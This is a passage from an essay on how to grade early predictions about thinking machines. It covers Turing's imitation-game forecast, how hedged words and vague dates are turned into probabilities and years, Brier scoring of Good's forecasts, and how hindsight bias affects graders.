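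Later tests support the main result. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a replication with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the person 59 per cent of the time and ELIZA 17 per cent. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested in Finland whether an unfamiliar language and culture would expose a model. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The sample is small, but even allowing for chance, the rate of correct identification is probably below 65 per cent.

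The event Turing described has therefore happened, about 75 years after he wrote instead of fifty. His storage estimate was less accurate and seems too low, judging by the models known to have managed the game. LLaMa-3.1-405B contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, so even at one bit each it would need about 400 times the capacity he thought sufficient. A much smaller program might also manage the game.

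Rapaport splits Turing's second forecast in two and finds that the use of words has changed but general educated opinion has not. The split is useful, but at one point he rewords the second half as whether educated people agree that a machine has passed the Turing test, which Turing did not predict. On Turing's own wording, Rapaport thinks most people no longer find "machines can think" a contradiction in terms. But he also describes a continuing dispute over whether language models are intelligent, so anyone who tells educated people that these models think should still expect to be contradicted.

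### "Pass the Turing test by 2000"

Later writers usually quote a shorter forecast. Armstrong and Sotala list it as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000", and Armstrong and colleagues repeat this in 2014. Both papers also describe it as an estimate of a "30% pass rate", which a hurried reader could mistake for a 30 per cent chance of success. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, merges the two forecasts into a claim that people would generally accept computers as thinking by about 2000 because of how well they answered questions. The University of Reading quoted Kevin Warwick, a visiting professor there, as saying Turing had predicted that "in time this test would be passed", which leaves out the date and turns a failed forecast into a successful one. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* is more careful, because although it refers to passing "at a reasonably sophisticated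 level", it keeps the 70 per cent and the five minutes.

Shortening Turing's forecast hides the difference between his prediction and his test. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70 per cent figure and the five-minute limit are part of his forecast for 2000, not the test's criterion. When Turing introduced the game, he asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often when a machine took part as when the players were a man and a woman. Gray thought that judges in the human game are right about 70 per cent of the time, which would make the two standards the same, but neither he nor Turing gave any data.

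The shortening makes no difference for the year 2000, because programs failed by any standard, but it matters for later dates. GPT-4.5 without a persona meets Turing's threshold, since interrogators identified it correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time, but it fails if passing means that interrogators do no better than chance. Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is ambiguous in the same way. Armstrong and Sotala say it needs no rewording, but it doesn't specify the judges, the length of the conversation or the pass mark.

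### Strictness and charity

The main argument for literal reading is that it stops graders from rescuing a failed prediction after the fact. Once a deadline has passed, a sympathetic grader can stretch "about fifty years", emphasize the word "possible" or accept a contest with 30 judges, and each concession looks small. Literal reading also makes two graders more likely to agree. The software engineer Dan Luu applied the strict reading when he regraded several futurists' predictions.

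But a literal grader can be lenient. Taken alone, the word "possible" would prevent a verdict on Turing's prediction in 2000, and only the context allows one. Literal grading also loses information, because it gives the same mark to Turing, whose event arrived 25 years late, and to someone who predicted an event that never happens.

Those who favour charity reply that early writers did not expect their predictions to be scored. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and called his beliefs conjectures, which he valued because "they suggest useful lines of research". A conjecture that something will happen in "about fifty years" does not commit its author to an exact date, which is a good reason to ignore an error of a few years. This defence is weaker for Turing than for most early writers, though, because he chose the numbers himself and proposed the experiment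 that would test them.

Charitable readings have no natural limit. Suppose a grader lets a forecast run over by 20 per cent of the time the author allowed. Turing's deadline then moves from 2000 to 2010, and he still fails. With an allowance of 50 per cent, it moves to 2025, the year Jones and Bergen published their results, and he just succeeds. A grader who knows those dates can produce either verdict by choosing the allowance, so graders have to fix it in advance and apply it to every author. Any other charitable change should rest on something the author wrote, as the deadline of 2000 does.

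### Compound predictions

Many early predictions combine several claims, and a grader can either mark each claim separately or require all of them to be true. If a prediction makes four independent claims, each with an 80 per cent chance of coming true, the forecaster will get 80 per cent of them right on average, but all four only 41 per cent of the time. Requiring every claim to be true therefore lowers the scores of writers who give more detail. Marking claims separately can inflate scores, because a writer can add safe claims to a bold one and get credit for them.

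The best guide is whether the author could have been right about one part and wrong about another. The five minutes, the average interrogator and the 70 per cent are not separate predictions. They describe a single event, and "five minutes" cannot come true by itself. The storage estimate can stand alone, because Turing defended it separately. So can the forecast about opinion, which has two parts of its own. This gives four claims:

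| Claim | End of 2000 | Now, read literally | Now, read charitably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogators are right no more than 70% of the time | False | False, because the deadline passed | True, about 25 years late |
| A billion bits of storage is enough | Untested | Unproven | Probably too low |
| The use of words has changed | False | False, because the deadline passed | True, but late |
| Educated opinion has changed | False | False, because the deadline passed | Disputed |

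A grader who publishes only one verdict on Turing's imitation game forecast has to choose between "false" and "true but late", and readers won't learn that the choice depended on the date. Publishing both verdicts shows them that Turing was right about what machines would be able to do but wrong about when. In 2000 the forecast had failed under both readings, so the verdict at that time didn't depend on which reading the grader preferred.

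Suppose one forecaster gets five predictions out of ten right on both the literal and the charitable reading, and another gets two right literally and eight charitably. If the grader averages the two readings, both forecasters score five, even though the second forecaster's score depends on how generously the grader reads. Reporting the scores as "5 to 5" and "2 to 8" shows the difference.

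## Turning hedged words and missing dates into numbers

Even when graders agree on what event a passage predicts, they can't score it without numbers for how likely the author thought the event was and when the author expected it. Many early writers gave neither, so graders have to supply both, and their numbers may differ.

### Words for odds

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, although they had all agreed to the same wording.

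Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, told this story to argue that analysts should stick to a few phrases with fixed meanings. He and a colleague, Max Foster, had begun with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that neither the evidence nor the readers could support such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and settled on five levels between certainty and impossibility:

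| Phrase | Probability | Margin | Some accepted equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | highly likely, virtually certain |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | likely, we believe |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | chances a little better, or a little less |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | unlikely, we doubt |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | |

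Even Kent did not keep to the numbers exactly. In a note below the chart, he told readers that "unlikely" meant about one chance in four, not 30 per cent.

Kent's table has no row for "possible". He reserved the word, along with "may", "might" and "could", for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he banned adjectives such as "serious" in front of it. This makes early writers on thinking machines hard to grade. Minsky wrote that machines "may surpass us" and Wiener that they "may be both effective and dangerous", and by Kent's usage neither man stated any odds. Kent admitted that in ordinary speech "possible" often means a fairly low chance, somewhere below 20, 30 or 40 per cent.

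Kent's scale was a rule for writers in one profession, and Good, Minsky and Wiener never agreed to follow it. Readers also differ in how they interpret such words. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey that accompanied Kent's article, Wark found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Kent listed "likely" as an equivalent of "probable", but in a 1983 study, people's interpretations of it ranged from 0.3 to 0.8.

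Misreadings of this kind have had serious consequences. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 per cent, but told President Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance". Its author meant "not too good", while Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

Some of Kent's colleagues objected to the whole exercise, and one complained that he was trying to give language "a bogus precision". The complaint also applies to graders. Turning Minsky's "may" into 0.3 makes the sentence gradable, but it also attributes to him a belief he may never have held.

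### Asking readers what a text implies

A grader can rely less on personal judgement by asking several other people what a passage implies. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, turned this idea into a procedure with four steps:

1. Researchers extract the forecasts from a document under a written protocol, keeping close to the original wording and leaving out conditional predictions.
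2. Several readers study the document and write down the probability it implies for each event, whatever they believe themselves. The researchers average their answers.
3. Raters who have seen neither the document nor the probabilities investigate each event and judge whether it happened.
4. The researchers score the averages as if the author had stated them.

To test the method, three people each read the same 14 documents about terrorism and about politics in the Middle East and Africa. The documents contained 237 forecasts. For the 201 events to which all three gave a probability, their answers had a correlation of 0.70, which is fairly good agreement. But some readers gave consistently higher probabilities than others, with one averaging 0.71 and another 0.62. When two raters both judged whether an event had happened, they agreed 79 per cent of the time.

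The researchers settled on an outcome for 187 events. The probabilities readers inferred differed from how often the events happened by an average of 11 percentage points. For example, readers put 51 events at about 90 per cent, and 41 of them (80 per cent) came true. Tetlock's political experts, who had stated their probabilities as numbers, were about 15 points out on the same measure. Readers can therefore recover useful information from vague wording, at least in documents intended as forecasts.

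The method works less well when a text describes an intention. One document described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. The three readers inferred probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50 that Turkey would do so, and the two raters then disagreed about whether it had. Early writing about AI contains many such statements, including Good's plan to start with the mind of a small lizard.

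Readers also have to separate what a text implies from what they believe, because the two can differ sharply. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* describes analysts who read a report and moved their own probabilities in the opposite direction from the one it implied, and who tended to be right to do so. Similarly, knowing that no ultraintelligent machine appeared by 2000 may affect the number a reader writes down for Good's prediction. Lehner and colleagues tested for this effect by comparing 11 documents that people read years after the forecast period with three that they read near its start. Calibration was about equally good in both groups, but the documents differed, and few of their forecasts were as famous as the ones in the history of AI.

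The results also depend on which forecasts authors choose to publish. Lehner and colleagues attribute the documents' high average error partly to their authors leaving out easy forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who publishes only predictions held with about 75 per cent confidence will have an average gap of about 0.37 between probability and outcome. Lehner and colleagues therefore trust calibration more than average error. Early AI writers also left out easy forecasts, such as that computers would still exist in ten years. But Good and Minsky made too few forecasts to test their calibration, so a grader can only use their average error.

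### The Brier score and Good's prediction

The usual measure of error for probabilities is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, which is a convenient baseline. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, give the example of a 60 per cent forecast that Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2018. The forecast would have scored 0.16 if he had fallen by then, but he stayed until December 2024, so it scores 0.36.

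Squaring the error rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p. The score the forecaster should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. Without the square, forecasters could lower their expected error by exaggerating. A forecaster who is 70 per cent sure would expect an average error of 0.42 by stating 0.7, but only 0.30 by claiming certainty. Historical authors did not know that anyone would score them, but a grader still needs a measure that doesn't favour those who overstated their confidence.

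Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, considered it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so o is 0 and the score is p². If the phrase means 0.51, Good scores 0.26. If it means 0.70, he scores 0.49, and if it means 0.75, like Kent's "probable", he scores 0.56. He does worse than the baseline of 0.25 on every reading, but at 0.51 the difference is negligible.

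Taken literally, the phrase covers any probability from just above one half to certainty. Good was an expert on probability and defends, in the same paper, the idea that reasoning is logic plus probability, so he probably chose the words with care. That is a reason to take them literally, but it doesn't show where in the range his belief lay. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) generalises the Brier score to forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability. A simpler remedy is to publish the range of scores, which for Good runs from just above 0.25 to 1.

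Most quotations also leave out half of Good's sentence. He applied "more probable than not" to the joint claim that someone would build the machine and that it would be "the last invention that man need make". Two claims together cannot be more probable than either one alone. If Good gave the second claim an 80 per cent chance given the first, he must have given the machine a probability above 0.625, because 0.625 × 0.8 is 0.5. His score for the machine alone would then be worse than 0.39. He had some reason to doubt the second claim. Earlier in the paper he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it.

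The exact meaning of a hedge matters less when a confident forecast comes true. In 1961, Shannon called it "almost certain" that components would become smaller within a decade. Kent's scale converts that phrase to 0.93, and because the forecast came true, it scores 0.005. Any probability within Kent's margin would score below 0.02.

Hedges in warnings cause more trouble. If a grader translates "may" as 0.3, a warning gets a Brier score of 0.09 when the danger never arrives and a worse score of 0.49 when it does, because the grader has turned the warning into a forecast that the danger probably won't come. It is better to record a bare "may" as a claim that something is possible and leave it out of the Brier scores.

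### What is lost when numbers become words

Words such as "probable" lose some information even if every reader understands them the same way. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics, in which 1,832 people gave percentage forecasts on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. The researchers calculated the forecasts' Brier scores, then divided the scale from 0 to 100 into a few equal categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and calculated the scores again.

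With seven categories, about as many as Kent's scale has if certainty and impossibility are counted, scores worsened by an average of 2 per cent. With three categories, such as low, medium and high confidence, they worsened by 12 per cent, and with two by 31 per cent. Among the "superforecasters", the top 2 per cent of performers, scores worsened by a median of 10 per cent with seven categories, 55 per cent with three and 142 per cent with two. These figures are large partly because superforecasters' original scores were so low that even a small increase was a large percentage.

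Good's phrase belongs to the two-category system because it indicates only which half of the scale he meant. Under the researchers' rule, its value would be 0.75, the midpoint of the upper half, which is also Kent's figure for "probable".

The results suggest that most early forecasters would have lost little accuracy by using only seven well-understood phrases. But the tournament forecasts came an average of 76 days before the question closed, while Good was looking more than thirty years ahead, and it is unclear whether anyone can make fine distinctions over that span. The researchers also knew which category each forecast belonged to, whereas someone reading a 1960s paper has to guess, so the loss is probably larger than in the tournament.

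### Turning vague dates into years

Dates need similar treatment. When a document did not state its forecast period, Lehner and colleagues chose one and asked readers for the probability that the event would happen in that period. People who study predictions of human-level AI usually fix the probability instead, and look for the year in which the author thought its arrival became more likely than not.

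Armstrong and Sotala reduced each prediction in the MIRI dataset to a single "median" year. Armstrong explains his rules in *AI timeline prediction data*. He took the midpoint of a range, rounded down, or the year to which an author gave a 50 per cent chance. If an author gave a date only for partial or superintelligent AI, Armstrong used it without adjustment. For phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century", he had to decide from the surrounding text whether the author meant a range or an end date. He invited others to make their own estimates from a version of the data without his, and asked them to choose their criteria in advance.

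The project AI Impacts later recoded the predictions, giving each up to two calendar years, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains. The "minimum probable year" is the earliest year by which the author's statement makes AI more likely than not. The "maximum improbable year" is the latest year by which it makes AI less likely than not. A prediction of AI "in about 2045" gets 2045 for both. A statement disagreeing that AI will exist in 2050 gets only a maximum improbable year of 2050, because it doesn't indicate when the speaker does expect AI.

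Each system fails on different statements. Suppose that in 2000 one person expected AI "in about 100 years" and another expected it "within about 100 years". They probably meant much the same thing. But if the grader treats "within" as a range and takes the midpoint, the single-year method gives 2100 for the first and 2050 for the second. AI Impacts' method gives both a minimum probable year of 2100.

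Suppose someone says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000. AI Impacts would record a minimum probable year of 3000, although the speaker may expect AI within decades and have chosen a distant date for emphasis. The midpoint rule gives 2500, which is no better. AI Impacts points out that its minimum probable years are therefore upper limits on when people expected AI, and that they depend partly on which year a speaker or interviewer happened to bring up. Across the dataset, the two methods differ by only a few years at the median, but the gap can be far larger for an individual.

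Midpoints also work badly for very wide ranges. In 1977 John McCarthy said AI would take "five to 500 years". The ordinary midpoint is about 252 years, which gives 2229. But people who give such a range are usually thinking in multiples, so a better midpoint is 50 years, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the upper one. That gives 2027, about two centuries earlier.

For other phrases, the deadline depends on facts about the author. Minsky wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people "within our lifetime". Muehlhauser notes that Minsky was 33 at the time and died in 2016. A man of that age could then expect to live roughly another forty years, so a grader should prefer a deadline of about 2000 to one of 2016, because Minsky's readers in 1961 couldn't have known when he would die.

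### How Good's dates moved

Good made at least four forecasts of roughly the same event in eleven years. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between about 13 and 30 years. In 1962 he named 1978. The 1965 paper gave the end of the century, and Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, moved the date to "c. 1994 ± 10". The useful brain of 1959 is not quite the ultraintelligent machine of 1965, but Good expected only a very short interval between them. The two coding systems turn his statements into these years:

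| Published | Single median year | Minimum probable year | Maximum improbable year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1979 | 1979 | 1979 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 1978 | 1978 |
| 1965 | 1982 or 2000 | 2000 | None |
| 1970 | 1994 | 1994 | 1994 |

Good's 1965 statement is compatible with his earlier one, because someone who expects a machine in 1978 should also think it more probable than not by 2000. He also finished the first draft of the 1965 paper in April 1963, soon after he had published the 1978 date. But coding the 1965 entry as a single date can create a change of mind that the text doesn't support. If the grader reads "within the twentieth century" as an end date, Good seems to move from 1978 to 2000 and then to 1994. If the grader takes the midpoint, his predictions seem to get steadily later. The only clear revision is between 1962 and 1970, when he moved the date from 1978 to 1994.

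The entry for 1959 leaves out a condition. Good's 20 years applied only if somebody built the brain within a century, which he thought was "odds on". Suppose "odds on" meant 60 per cent, and the range of 13 to 30 years covered the middle two-thirds of his expectations, with one-sixth on either side. The chance he gave to success was then 0.6 × 1/2, or 30 per cent, by 1979 and 0.6 × 5/6, or 50 per cent, by 1989. That puts the year of even odds at 1989, ten years later than the table shows. If "odds on" meant 90 per cent, the year would be about 1980.

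Good's revision deserves some credit, because 1994 was less wrong than 1978 and he published it before the earlier date had passed. It makes little difference to a score on whether the machine would exist by 2000, since both dates imply a better than even chance. Good also gave a range that ended in 2004, so his prediction could still fail, and it would be unfair to accuse him of moving the date to avoid ever admitting a mistake.

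Datasets tend to omit such revisions. To avoid counting people twice, AI Impacts removed predictions that the same person made less than ten years apart. Under that rule, a grader could keep Good's forecasts from 1959 and 1970, but a grader who started with his 1962 forecast would have to drop the 1970 one and lose the revision.

### Claims with no date

If graders count only settled predictions, a writer can easily get a perfect record by leaving out dates, because events can confirm an undated prediction but never refute it. Suppose two writers make the same ten predictions, one with a twenty-year deadline and the other with no dates, and three come true within twenty years. The first writer then has three successes out of ten, while the second has three out of three, with seven still open.

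A grader can remove this advantage by assuming a waiting time. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, meaning that the event has the same chance of happening in every year in which it hasn't happened yet. Let M be the median wait, the time by which the event has an even chance of having happened. After M years the chance that it has not happened is one half, after 2M years it is a quarter, and in general after T years it is

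2^(−T/M).

The grader can then treat the undated claim as a forecast that the event will happen within T years, with probability 1 − 2^(−T/M), and give it a Brier score. The results after 40 years are:

| Assumed median wait (M) | Chance of no event in 40 years | Brier score if it has not happened | Brier score if it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 40 years | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
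| 100 years | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.57 |

The grader has to assume a value for M because the author never stated one, and that choice can turn a bad score into a good one. Assuming a long wait reduces the penalty for a claim that has not come true, but it also reduces the author's credit if the event does happen. A grader who assumes long waits for the failures and short ones for the successes can make anybody look like a good forecaster.

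The same figures show how much a claim should lose support as years pass without the event. Suppose a reader first gives equal odds to the claim and to the event never happening. After 40 years without the event, the claim's probability falls from 50 per cent to 20 per cent if M is 20, since 0.25/(0.25 + 1) is 0.2. If M is 100, it falls only to 43 per cent. The probability falls faster when M is smaller, but it never reaches zero, so the wait alone cannot refute the claim.

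Sometimes the author's other statements suggest a value. In 1957 Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Muehlhauser thinks the phrase suggests a few decades, because Simon made several ten-year forecasts in the same talk. That would support an M of 20 or 30 years.

When the text gives no hint of a timescale, the grader can use an estimate from the author's contemporaries. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years. If the answers in the second group were spread evenly over that range, the median was a little over 40 years. M = 40 is therefore easier to defend than 20 or 100 for a claim about human-level AI from that period.

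A constant hazard is a doubtful assumption for inventions, which usually require years of preparation. With M = 20, it gives a 37 per cent chance of success in the first 13 years and a 35 per cent chance that the wait will exceed 30. Good's 1959 guess had the same median, but if his range covered the middle two-thirds of his expectations, he gave each of those outcomes only about a 17 per cent chance. For an author who thought as he did, the constant hazard is too harsh on a claim that is still unfulfilled after ten years and too lenient on one still unfulfilled after forty. A grader who has evidence that an author expected such a pattern should use that evidence. Otherwise the formula is a reasonable starting point, provided the grader chooses M before looking up the outcome and also publishes the scores for a shorter and a longer wait.

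## Graders who already know what happened

A grader can choose a median wait before looking up an outcome, but anyone interested in Simon's chess forecast already knows that the world champion in 1967 was human. Graders also know the outcomes of most other famous early predictions about thinking machines. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was, can therefore affect every step of the grading.

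### The founding experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper by Fischhoff, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In one, students read a description of roughly 150 words of a real but unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of those groups read something false.

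With about 20 students in each group, the average answers for the war were:

| Outcome | Students told nothing | Students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told roughly doubled the odds they gave, on average, and had the most effect when the outcome had seemed unlikely.

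Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The effect shrank only to 9.2 points, and the drop was small enough to be chance. In a final experiment, students who had read an outcome guessed the answers of students who had not, and overestimated them by 8.7 points. A grader who judges how hard a forecast was in 1960 has much the same task.

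Some of this change can be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence. The failure of Simon's forecast is a good reason to conclude that chess was harder to program than he thought, but not that his audience in 1957 could have known this.

Hindsight also distorts people's memories of their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974, published as a journal article in 1975), Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to give probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Later, without advance warning, they asked the students to recall or reconstruct those probabilities and then say which events had happened.

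When about two weeks separated the two questionnaires, 67 per cent of the students tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened. When three to six months separated them, 84 per cent did. On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, someone who had given an event a 20 per cent chance remembered giving it about 61 per cent. The effect was weaker for events the students believed had not happened, with 57 per cent showing it.

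These results are a reason to distrust what forecasters later say they believed. Minsky could have been sincere but wrong when he said in 1997 that he had been a realist in 1970.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Chen and colleagues (*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, 2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants. They found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73 per cent of those who did not. They also repeated a 1977 experiment on how people judge research results. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports an effect of 0.40 standard deviations for that repeat, with 608 participants.

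In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered version of the ignore-the-outcome experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. An exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons gave an effect of 0.12, with a confidence interval that reached only 0.37, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two studies. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. Like Seda's, it examined depressive symptoms, so the two may not be fully independent.

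An older review falls between these results. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small average correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. The size of the effect varied with how familiar people were with the task and what kind of outcome information they received.

Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain, especially among people grading AI forecasts. It could be stronger in people who grade Simon's predictions than in Fischhoff's students, who learned the outcome of an obscure war a few minutes before judging how likely it had been. Simon's graders have known the outcome for years and have often read explanations of why he was wrong.

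### How hindsight changes a grade

A grader may mistake a vague phrase for the name of something that came later. Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) includes expert forecasts of a "central data storage facility with wide access" for retrieving information. A modern reader will probably think of the internet, which has no central facility. Another item, newspapers and magazines "printed in home" by remote facsimile, looks like online news but describes a machine that prints on paper.

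A grader who knows about a later invention notices the words that match it and pays less attention to the rest, much as students who thought the British had won saw the officers' caution as important. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of Pearl Harbor, on warnings: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." A grader can guard against this by listing what else would have fit the same words at the time. In 1964, a government archive that offices could consult by telephone line would have counted as a central data store with wide access. The grader can therefore credit the forecast with expecting remote access to stored information, but not with foreseeing the internet.

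Hindsight also makes correct forecasts look easy. Suppose people in 1960 gave an event a 20 per cent chance, one forecaster gave it 60 per cent, and it happened. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.16 and everyone else's is 0.64, a lead of 0.48. If hindsight doubles the odds, as it did on average for Fischhoff's students, the grader will think people in 1960 gave the event a 33 per cent chance. A 33 per cent forecast would have scored 0.44, so the forecaster's lead falls to 0.28. Shannon's 1961 forecast about smaller components could lose credit this way, because few people today can imagine the components not shrinking.

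Hindsight can also make failed forecasts look more foolish than they were. But the Nixon study found a weaker effect for events that did not happen, so hindsight may lead graders to undervalue early writers' successes more than it leads them to exaggerate the failures.

Some grading projects try to correct for easy predictions by rating their difficulty, as Arb did for its three science-fiction writers. This is sensible, but a grader rating difficulty today has to guess what people expected decades ago, and hindsight bias can distort that guess too. Fischhoff found the largest distortions for outcomes that had seemed least likely, so difficulty ratings may be least reliable for bold forecasts that came true, the ones graders most want to reward.

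### Testing the remedies

Warning graders about hindsight bias is easy, but Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warnings have no discernible effect.

Hiding the author's name keeps graders from favouring Minsky or one of his critics, but they still know how events turned out. It also doesn't work for many famous predictions, since anyone who knows the history will recognise Simon's sentence about chess. None of the hindsight experiments tested hiding names, so the reason to do it is fairness.

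Hiding the outcome would help more. Fischhoff chose obscure events so that his students would not know what had happened, and a grading project could achieve the same effect by recruiting readers who know little about the history of computing. They could judge what a forecast meant and how confident it sounded, and other people could check the outcome. Lehner and colleagues divided the work in a similar way. The method suits forecasts about translation or office automation in the 1970s better than a forecast about chess, because almost everyone knows that computers now play chess well.

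Writing the criteria before checking the outcome resembles preregistration, in which scientists publish their hypotheses and plans before they see their data. Advocates have argued that preregistration protects researchers from hindsight bias. Hartmut Blank and colleagues tested this on 351 people presenting posters at conferences and published the results in 2026. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports that they found almost no correlation (−0.01) between preregistering a study and how expected the results seemed afterwards. van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, also note a lack of evidence that preregistration prevents bias.

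Blank's study measured how presenters felt about their own results and did not assign anyone to preregister, so it is not a direct test of grading. A grader of old forecasts is also in a weaker position than a scientist with a new experiment, because the grader already knows the outcome when writing the criteria. Written criteria are still useful because they let readers see whether the grader changed the rules for a favourite author, even if they don't make the outcome feel less obvious.

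The next remedy is to ask graders to explain how events could have gone otherwise. Fischhoff suggested in 1975 that people who know an outcome may find it hard to imagine others, which would make the known outcome seem more likely than it was. If he was right, writing out an alternative should help. For Shannon's forecast, a grader might describe how integrated circuits could have stayed too unreliable or expensive for ordinary computers until the 1970s. In 2025 Fischhoff wrote only that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives "might help". This is weak support, but the other remedies have even less. Graders could also overcorrect, since someone with a good imagination can explain any successful forecast as luck.

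Averaging several graders' estimates reduces their individual errors but not the bias they share. Suppose hindsight raises every grader's estimate by 10 points, and individual estimates also vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. Averaging nine graders cuts the random part to 15/√9, or 5 points, but the average is still 10 points too high. In Fischhoff's first experiment, just over 70 per cent of the students who read an outcome gave it a higher probability than the average among students who had not, so much of the error was shared.

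Disagreement among graders is evidence that a forecast is vague, so a project should publish any disagreement. Agreement is less informative, because nine graders who all know that no machine matched the human mind by 1980 may agree for that reason alone.

### What a panel expected in 1964

A better way to judge difficulty is to find out what people said at the time. Gordon and Helmer's report is one of the best sources because it records the dates experts predicted before anyone knew the answers. Olaf Helmer worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, where Theodore Gordon was a consultant. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and some of the reasons for them, and then answer again.

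Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Six panels, one of them on automation, each went through four rounds about two months apart. For many developments, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave the development an even chance of happening. They reported the median of those years and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers.

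One item on the automation panel's list was the "availability of a machine which comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". According to a note, "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. This is an unusually good resolution criterion for 1964. The item is almost certainly the source of the phrase "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in the report's summary of the year 2000, which Muehlhauser cited as an example of a forecast too vague to grade. A grader who goes back to the questionnaire therefore has a much clearer claim to score.

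High-IQ machines appear in Gordon and Helmer's description of the world in 2000 but not in their description of 1984, so the panel's median date was probably between those years. The item's position in the list fits this, since it falls between items with medians of 1979 and 2010. No such machine existed by 2000, so the forecast failed.

Good's 1965 forecast was less unusual at the time than it seems now. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. Around the same time, at least half of a panel of automation experts gave even odds or better to a machine with a very high IQ by 2000. Good's forecast was still bolder than the panel's, because his machine had to surpass every human at everything.

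The quartiles measure disagreement between experts, not how uncertain each one was. For reliable weather forecasts, an early round gave a median of 1975 and an upper quartile of 1988. The upper quartile means that three-quarters of the experts gave at least even odds of reliable forecasts by 1988, but it is easy to misread as a 75 per cent chance of them by then.

Panelists sometimes disagreed so much that the median is of little use. Two panels considered a "man-machine symbiosis" in which a direct link between brain and computer would extend a person's intelligence. The automation panel's median date was 2010, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600. The science panel's was 2020, with quartiles of 1990 and never. A grader judging whether such a forecast was bold in 1964 should report the whole range.

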